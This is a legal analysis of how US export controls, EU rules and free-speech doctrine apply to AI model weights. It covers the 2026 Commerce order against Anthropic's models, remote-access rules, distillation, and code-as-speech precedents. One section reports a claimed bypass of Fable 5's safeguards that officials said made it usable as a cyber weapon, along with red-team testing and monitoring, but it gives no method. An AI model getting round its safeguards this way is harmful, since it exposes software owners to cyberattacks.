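The exclusion for open weights follows a general principle of the EAR. Under section 734.7 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software is outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* relies on this section to explain why its open-source projects are not subject to the EAR.

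The wording leaves some doubt about weights released with conditions. The section is about restrictions on dissemination, so a licence that forbids military use but allows sharing probably meets the test. A licence that forbids recipients to pass the file on probably doesn't, even if anyone can sign up to download it.

Leaked weights are harder to classify. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so an engineer who posts stolen weights on a foreign website might have exported them without a licence. But section 734.7 does not require the owner's consent to publication, so on a literal reading the leaked weights could count as published. If the model was the best available, its leak could also have released weaker closed models from the control.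 By contrast, the 2025 rule's security guidelines for data centres exempted only "intentional publication".

Under the 2025 rule, a developer needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to a company in Brazil, but could publish them without a licence for anyone to download, including that company.

BIS defended leaving open weights uncontrolled because, in January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open release, which lets small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies build products such as translation tools, and governments examine the models for themselves. There is also a practical argument, because an export licence lets officials check who will receive something and how the recipient will protect it,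 and a public posting has no particular recipient. Officials could only permit or forbid the publication as a whole, which would invite constitutional objections.

Critics of the exclusion can cite BIS's own reasons for controlling closed weights. BIS worried that someone with the file could more easily remove the safeguards, that a malicious group would have the capability permanently, and that nobody could stop copies from spreading. These concerns apply at least as strongly to published weights. The exclusion also let a developer who expected BIS to refuse a licence get around the refusal, though at the expense of giving the model away.

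BIS's judgement was reasonable at the time. BIS said it held for "now" and promised to keep monitoring the risks. The weakness was that the exemption for open models had no upper limit on capability. If open models had caught up with closed ones, the most capable weights in the world could have been outside the control until BIS changed the rule. The exclusion for closed models weaker than the open ones would also have removed most other weights from the control.

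BIS could have written a narrower exclusion, because section 734.7 already has exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR, and so do files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm. Weights resemble these firearm files because both do something once a person loads them into common equipment, although the equipment for a large model costs far more than a 3D printer and the model has many more harmless uses than a file for a gun.

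### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, but on 13 May the Commerce Department said in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it.

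A press release does not repeal a regulation, however, so 4E091 stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was a "rule". The answer matters because agencies must submit their rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

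BIS took another year to finish the repeal. In February, it submitted a rule for White House review under an agenda entry that set out plans to rescind parts of the 2025 framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The outlet's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later.

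The repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that the rule removed ECCN 4E091. BIS kept a few chip-related parts of the old framework, such as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing hardware.

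### What covers weights now

No entry on the American control list now names model weights. Closed weights presumably fall under EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the EAR but have no specific entry. An exporter of an EAR99 item generally needs a licence only for an embargoed country such as Iran, a buyer on a government blacklist, or a forbidden use such as making weapons of mass destruction. An older entry might still cover an unusual model, such as one that a defence contractor trained to reproduce controlled design information. Published weights remain outside the EAR.

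An American developer can therefore sell a copy of its closed weights to the Brazilian company in the table without a licence, however much computation went into them. Even a sale to an ordinary commercial buyer in China may not need one, as long as no blacklist, forbidden use or special order applies. The government issued such an order for Anthropic's models in June 2026. Apart from the law, a developer that earns its money by selling access has little reason to hand over the weights.

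The November rule meanwhile tightened chip controls by requiring licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. American export law now restricts the equipment for making and running a powerful model more closely than the finished weights. Chip controls are easier to enforce because chips are physical and scarce, but they offer little protection once someone has a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run them.

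### The European Union

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation similarly has one list covering goods, software and technology. A 2025 update added quantum computers and some advanced computing chips but no entry for model weights. The European definition of technology fits weights even less well than the American one, because it covers "specific information necessary for the 'development', 'production' or 'use' of goods", while the American definition refers to any item, which can include software.

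Under EU law, sending controlled software or technology electronically to someone outside the Union is an export, and so is making it available online to people there. Material in the public domain is exempt, under a test much like the one in section 734.7. Under the EU definition, copyright restrictions do not take material out of the public domain, so an open-weight model released under a licence is easier to exempt, though a ban on passing the file on could still prevent the exemption.

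Unlisted items can need a licence if, for example, the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Member states decide on licences and can add controls for reasons of public security or human rights. A French developer could need permission to send closed weights to a weapons programme, but would ordinarily not need it to send them to a bank in Brazil. The EU has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so it does not claim control over a model that a Brazilian company trains in Brazil on chips made with Dutch machines.

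## Export controls: remote use of a model as an export

For years, BIS told companies that letting people abroad use software on an American server was not an export. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, took the opposite position in a letter to one company, Anthropic. It withdrew the order 18 days later, which left the legal question open.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 is particularly good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for government bodies and selected partners. Fable 5 was a weaker version for the general public.

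On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have either model. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the term includes a French student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own researchers.

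Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the public model stayed offline while the more powerful one came back. This makes some sense if the concern was about unknown users.

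On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back the next day with new filters that block more cybersecurity tasks. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the filters were so broad that some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model for a while.

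### Two accounts of the risk

The government acted after learning of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's position as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. By his account, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass, which Sacks considered grave enough to make the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Under Secretary Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited this kind of assessment to the Center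 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the release, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to catch and stop such attacks. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.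 More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the order.

Better evidence might not have ended the disagreement, because the two sides seem to have applied different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test (whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do) from a capability test (only whether the model has a dangerous ability). Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental-risk test. The capability test is easier for officials to apply but could cover nearly every leading model. Hoefer thinks the case for it is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

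That argument is much stronger for weights than for access. Anthropic switched off both models within hours, which it could not have done with copies on other people's machines. However, it could not undo anything users had already done with the models' answers.

### The two authorities in the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Commerce relied on. One of them, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The item doesn't need its own entry on the control list. Anthropic's weights were subject to the EAR, so the provision could apply to them.

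The worldwide scope is harder to justify. The provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce's best argument is the risk of diversion, since a Chinese agency could open an account through someone in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person because of it is unprecedented. The risk of false accounts is also a better reason to check identities than to exclude people by nationality.

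The other authority is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that section's interagency and public notice process before it singled out the models. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. That answer fits section 744.22 better than section 4817, which contains the procedure the members asked about.

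Commerce also has to show that there was an export. Both provisions let it require a licence for exports and similar transfers, but neither makes answering a prompt an export.

### What counts as a release

Under the EAR, a company can export something by sending it out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." The rule exists because a foreign engineer who studies secret blueprints in the United States can take the knowledge home without physically taking anything out of the country.

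A release happens when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Theoretical or potential access is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to chatbots and calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch". If the French student in Boston asks Fable 5 to translate a letter, she gets a translation but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has revealed its technology to her.

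The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. A company can give a foreign visitor in the United States a compiled program without making a deemed export, even if it would need a licence to show the visitor the source code.

Because of this exclusion, the rules for sharing weights with Anthropic's foreign staff depend on whether weights are software or technology. If weights are software, as Lord Justice Birss's reasoning in the British patent case suggests, they resemble object code more than source code, because a computer can use them but a person can't read them. Anthropic could give them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco without making a deemed export, although sending them to the same engineer in Paris would still be an ordinary export. If weights are technology, as BIS classified them in its 2025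 rule, giving the engineer a copy in San Francisco is a release. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both favour technology, but neither considers whether weights might count as object code, which is the best argument for treating them as software.

### BIS's opinions on cloud software

BIS's own advice is the main obstacle to Commerce treating remote use by customers abroad as an export. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company that hosts a program on an American server and lets foreigners use it does not export the program, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

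A customer who uses Fable 5 from Toronto seems to meet all these conditions, unless an answer contains controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

Advisory opinions are not regulations, and an agency can change its mind. There is a reasonable case for doing so here, because the opinions date from a time when hosted software mostly meant things like accounting programs, which don't give remote users dangerous capabilities. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A security agency may care most about the capability. But that is an argument for changing the rule, and the EAR's definitions of export and release still concern items and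 information.

### Weights, outputs or access

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might want to control. Each choice affects different people.

| What the government controls | Customers using the model remotely | Foreign employees in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Not affected, because they never receive the file | Affected if they can see or copy the file and weights count as technology |
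| Dangerous outputs | Affected when an answer contains controlled technology | Affected in the same way |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign customer affected, whatever they ask | Every foreign employee affected, even those who only use the chat page |

Controlling the weights fits the regulations best, but it would miss the problem that worried the government, because a customer doesn't need the weights to get around the safeguards. It would instead affect the company's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards and, over time, make it harder for American developers to hire abroad. The government seems to have recognised part of this problem, since it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 after two weeks. The restriction on them stayed in place for Fable 5, the model with the reported bypass,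 until the government lifted the whole order.

A control on outputs would avoid the difficulty over release, because the user clearly receives the answer. If a model gives someone in Tehran detailed instructions for producing a controlled item, those instructions could be technology under the EAR's definition, and sending them could be an export, however the weights themselves are classified.

But this theory does not fit the letter. Lutnick required a licence for the models by name, and did not describe any category of answers or identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone develop or use. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers that users have not yet requested are at most potential access, which BIS does not count as release. Most answers would not qualify anyway, because they are recipes, translations or facts already in print.

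The government can reply that it banned all foreign use as a precaution, because the filters meant to block only the dangerous answers had reportedly failed. Rozenshtein considers this the justification that Commerce would need, but it depends on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. It also does not fully justify the order. If the filters failed, Americans could get the dangerous answers too, and export law does not cover domestic misuse by Americans. The order protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones.

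### Whether distillation turns access into release

Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because a rival laboratory with access can distil the model. Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with it.

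The Harvard Law Review essay replies by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. The EAR excludes object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can slowly and imperfectly recover the source code from a compiled program. Handing over object code is therefore not a release, and by the same reasoning answering a prompt should not be one just because the model could be distilled.

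This reply works for the student in Boston but less well for a customer in Beijing, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States and sending a compiled program to Beijing is an export. The stronger reply in that case is that the customer receives neither the weights nor any other part of the program. Distillation produces different weights, and the EAR controls an item and the information about it, not everything that performs equally well.

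To train a new model by distillation on 2 trillion tokens, a developer would need 2 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. One person asking 50 questions a day would take about 110,000 years to collect them. Fine-tuning an existing model to imitate another takes far fewer answers, but still many more than ordinary use produces. The distillation argument might therefore support limits on bulk querying, or a licence for customers who want millions of answers, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence for a single question from a Canadian.

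### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

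Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and there is no reported decision in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government can now argue that the case is moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer is that Lutnick expressly kept the option to reimpose the controls. Kessler also told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers don't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. A developer that expects another such letter has good reason to cooperate, whether or not a court would uphold it.

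The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, a power Commerce had assumed it already had. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. The bill gives that view some support, but one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. BIS's own opinions are better evidence of whether it has the authority.

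Other existing powers would not have solved the problem easily. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary entry on the control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would be fairer than a private letter to one company, but listing an item does not make remote use of it an export. The Treasury's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, but the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

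### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

BIS returned to remote access in November 2026, this time for chips. Chinese companies that could not import the most advanced American chips could rent them in data centres in other countries, and under the 2009 opinion the rental was not an export. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that it wants to bring the treatment of remote access closer to its controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

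The new section 744.24 adds a condition to the export of chips but does not declare that renting one out is an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through an office in Singapore. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

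The threshold is 12,000,000 of a unit called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do, has a TPP of 16,000. The threshold therefore equals 750 such chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the chips in linked data centres that share work as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing them between two connected buildings. The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the owner needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already supplied more than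 the threshold must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 or face restrictions on future exports.

This design avoids the difficulty in Anthropic's case. The chip is a physical item that someone ships, and the EAR can still apply to it wherever it ends up, so BIS doesn't need to decide whether computing power crosses a border. Wiley observes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. BIS wrote this rule for remote use of chips five months after Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, but the rule doesn't depend on treating remote use as an export.

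The rule should make it harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models on rented chips. Suppose a company rents exactly 750 of the chips above and keeps them working at 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate for training. Together they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned 2025 control on weights, would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than ten years

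The limit does much less to stop a company from running a finished model. A model with a trillion weights, rounded to four bits each, fits in the memory of eight H100s, so a company at the threshold could run about 90 copies. It could also rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would hardly help with training, but it would work well for answering prompts because each copy runs independently.

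Data centres in the United States appear to fall outside the rule. The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. If a Chinese company rents that chip over the internet, BIS's older opinions still seem to govern the rental.

The rule also does not restrict which models people may use. It would not have stopped the foreign customers affected by the June order from using Fable 5 on American servers. It may affect a developer that serves a model to Chinese companies from chips abroad, since answering prompts uses computing power on the customer's behalf. But it applies only above the threshold, and a single dangerous answer uses a tiny fraction of that much computing power.

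BIS could try the same approach with weights. American developers sometimes place copies of closed models in foreign data centres to serve customers nearby, and sending those copies abroad is an export under any interpretation. BIS could require a licence when the developer knows that the data centre will offer the model to certain users, or could make identity checks and monitoring a condition of the licence. A developer could avoid such a rule by keeping the weights in the United States and answering foreign prompts from there. To cover remote access of this kind, Congress would have to make the access itself an act that triggers export controls.

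## Free speech: whether publishing weights is protected expression

American export law exempts published weights from its controls. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that exemption, or a state banned the release of certain models, developers would probably argue in court that posting a weight file is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it binds the states as well as the federal government. No reported ruling addresses whether it covers model weights. The nearest precedents concern encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs and files for 3D-printing guns.

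### What a court asks

A judge first asks whether the First Amendment applies to the activity, a question lawyers call coverage. If it does, the judge asks whether the government may restrict the activity anyway. How much the government has to prove depends on the kind of restriction.

| The rule restricts | What the government must show |
| --- | --- |
| Something other than speech | A rational reason |
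| Speech, for reasons unrelated to its content | Intermediate scrutiny: the rule furthers an important interest and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary |
| Speech, because of its content | Strict scrutiny: the rule is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest |
| Publication without official permission | Clear limits on the officials' discretion and access to a court, on top of a good reason for the rule |

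A city that bans loudspeakers after ten at night faces intermediate scrutiny and will probably win. If it bans only loudspeakers used to criticise the mayor, it faces strict scrutiny and will almost certainly lose. The last row concerns prior restraints, which judges distrust because they let an official silence people before anyone has heard them.

### How source code became speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later restated the code in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any of these forms. After he sued, the department conceded that the paper didn't need a licence. The Commerce Department took over the licensing in 1996, under rules that treated posting encryption software online as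 an export.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that encryption source code is expression because cryptographers write it for other people to read. It treated the export licence requirement as a prior restraint, so it did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The agencies had 90 days to decide, but the limit ended if they referred an application to the president.

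The rules also exempted source code printed on paper while covering the same code on a floppy disk. The trial judge in Bernstein's case, Marilyn Patel, found this distinction "untenable", according to MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. In the case of the bank employee Samarth Agrawal, however, whether the code was on paper determined whether taking it was theft.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion therefore has no legal force, although judges still cite it.

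Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs came under its licensing rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The judges said that a court should consider what a program does when it applies intermediate scrutiny to the restriction. They sent the case back to the trial court without applying that scrutiny themselves, because the department had just amended its rules.

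The third case was about DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted its source code and object code, the version a computer runs. Film studios sued him under the law against bypassing digital locks. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld the ban on posting DeCSS. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban was aimed at the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, not at what a reader could learn from the code.

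These three cases protect code less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests, though programmers often use it to summarize them. The first opinion is no longer precedent, the second did not decide whether the export rules were valid, and the third upheld the government's restriction.

### Gun files and functional code

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let someone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a licensed manufacturer, files that can program a printer to make a gun. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

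In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming its protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The court said judges should consider the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

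The court rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score cannot carry out a task just by being written. It also cited the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank can teach people how to rob banks but is still not speech. The company lost because it didn't explain in its complaint what its files contained, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had invited it to add those facts and it declined, so no court has decided whether these files are speech.

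Defense Distributed also argued that its files were speech because they were information. It relied on a 2011 case about pharmacy records, in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and sharing information is speech. The Third Circuit replied that this remark was not part of the holding. It thought the gun files had more in common with aeronautical charts, which another court had compared to a compass. A pilot uses a chart to fly the plane, not to learn what its author thought. Weights fit this comparison well, since the people who run a model rely on numbers they never look at.

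Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the US Supreme Court to take the case. It argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early, and that function should affect how far the government may regulate code, not whether the First Amendment applies. The petition cites a 2022 opinion in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., called writing code protected speech, though the government had conceded that point. A federal judge in Florida has adopted the Third Circuit's test. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey first declined to respond, the Supreme Court asked for a response in September, and the state filed one on 25 November. By early December, the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

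The company says its gun files "do not self-execute" and are "mere information stores", and a developer could say the same of a weight file, which does nothing until inference code loads it. If the Sixth Circuit's approach prevails, a developer would have a fair chance of getting a court to review the government's reasons. Under the Third Circuit's, the developer would first have to explain what its file communicates, and nobody can explain what most of the numbers in a large model mean.

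### The argument that weights are speech

The dispute over weights began in earnest in 2024, when a Commerce Department agency asked for public comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla led a joint comment, signed by civil-society groups and academics, warning that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. CDT (2024) added in its own comment that the government may need to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits government power over both publishing and using open models.

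The scientific argument for protecting weights is roughly that researchers who report that a network has learned something surprising often post the weights so that others can check. A description can't fully replace the file, because retraining the network may give a different result. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because it is the most precise way to communicate about programming, and the argument is that weights deserve similar protection as the most precise record of what training produced.

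*Corley* supports this argument more strongly than the other two cases because they concerned only source code, while *Corley*'s reasoning also covers object code, which is almost as hard to read as weights. According to the Third Circuit's summary of the opinion, commands to a computer are never speech, but code that one programmer sends to another can be, including object code, because a person can get information from it.

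An essay in Lawfare makes a different argument, based on the fact that a language model's weights reflect statistical patterns in the speech it was trained on. This argument seems weaker, because a spam filter's settings also come from people's emails, but the filter's owner doesn't communicate anything by having them.

### The argument that they are a machine part

Rozenshtein accepts that source code can be speech, because people write it partly for each other. He argues that weights are different because people don't use them to exchange ideas. Even skilled engineers can't read them, and they serve mainly as instructions to a computer. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes sharing weights as conduct.

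Rozenshtein quotes an example from Kerr to show why the Sixth Circuit's reasoning is too broad. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone and let them take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, almost every object would be speech, since each is a good source of information about itself.

Rozenshtein also considers the objection that scientific data is just as hard to read. A page of raw seismograph readings means little to most people, yet a ban on publishing it would look like censorship. He replies that seismograph readings describe the world, while people mainly use weights to run a model.

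His point about function is his strongest. His point about readability is weaker, because the First Amendment plainly covers digital photographs, even though nobody can read the numbers in them and no human typed them in. However, a photograph file always shows the picture that the photographer chose to publish, whereas a weight file produces answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. It is hard to say that a developer communicates those answers by posting the file.

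The export rules could make it somewhat harder for the government to argue that publishing weights is not protected speech. BIS classified weights in 2025 as "technology", which the rules define as a kind of information, and a developer would surely quote that definition in court. The definition might not help much in the Third Circuit, where information is not automatically speech.

One of the two exceptions Rozenshtein allows is posting weights as a protest against AI regulation, much as opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny, as it did against the draft-card burners.

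The other exception concerns the people who use models. A video game's object code may not be speech, but the government still can't ban a game, because players have a right to the game itself. Banning the release of a model could interfere with its users' rights in a similar way. This depends partly on whether a model's answers are speech, which Salib (2024) denies. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many are, though the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide. Rozenshtein adds that most users reach models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That answer works well for someone who wants help with an essay, but poorly for a researcher who has to examine the file or a hospital that can't send its records to another company.

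### Three releases

Suppose a university laboratory trains a small network to study how such systems learn arithmetic, and posts the weights so that other researchers can analyse the network and test the laboratory's findings. Under the Third Circuit's test, the purpose (sharing an experimental result) and the audience (other researchers) favour the laboratory, though the technical nature of the file does not. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would probably cover the publication too. Rozenshtein's argument is weakest here because hardly anyone would use this network as a tool, since pocket calculators do arithmetic better.

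Suppose a company posts the weights of a powerful coding model to attract customers to its paid hosting service. The profit motive doesn't weaken its First Amendment claim, since newspapers also publish for profit. But most people who download the file will use it to write software without examining the weights. Under the Third Circuit's test, the First Amendment probably wouldn't protect this release. Under the Sixth Circuit's, it might, since some recipients will study the weights. The company would do better to rely on its users' rights.

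In a third case, the same company publishes the same weights with a paper that explains what certain parts of the network do and how readers can check this. The First Amendment covers the paper, as the State Department eventually accepted for Bernstein's. That doesn't mean it also covers the weights, just as an article about an engine doesn't turn the engine into speech. Otherwise every developer could get protection for its weights by attaching a short paper.

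But the paper gives the company evidence it lacked in the second case. Some readers will now use the file to test a published claim, and the Ninth Circuit treated peer review as significant when it decided that Bernstein's source code was expressive. A court following the Third Circuit would have to examine the particular use the government is restricting. It could protect a researcher who sends the weights to reviewers but not the company that offers the same file to a million customers.

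Unlike most of the labels that lawyers try to apply to weights, speech depends on what people are doing with the file. This makes the law hard to predict, because a developer may not know who will download its model, or why, until after the release.

### Informational materials and sanctions

Congress has written some protection for speech into sanctions law. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries during a declared emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the sanctions. In 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using the Act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. An American company therefore doesn't need a licence to sell a novel in Iran, as it would to sell a tractor.

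Most of the materials on the statute's list are things people read, watch or listen to, and weights are not. But the list is only illustrative and includes CD-ROMs, and the exemption applies regardless of format. A court could read the exemption as covering weights or as excluding them.

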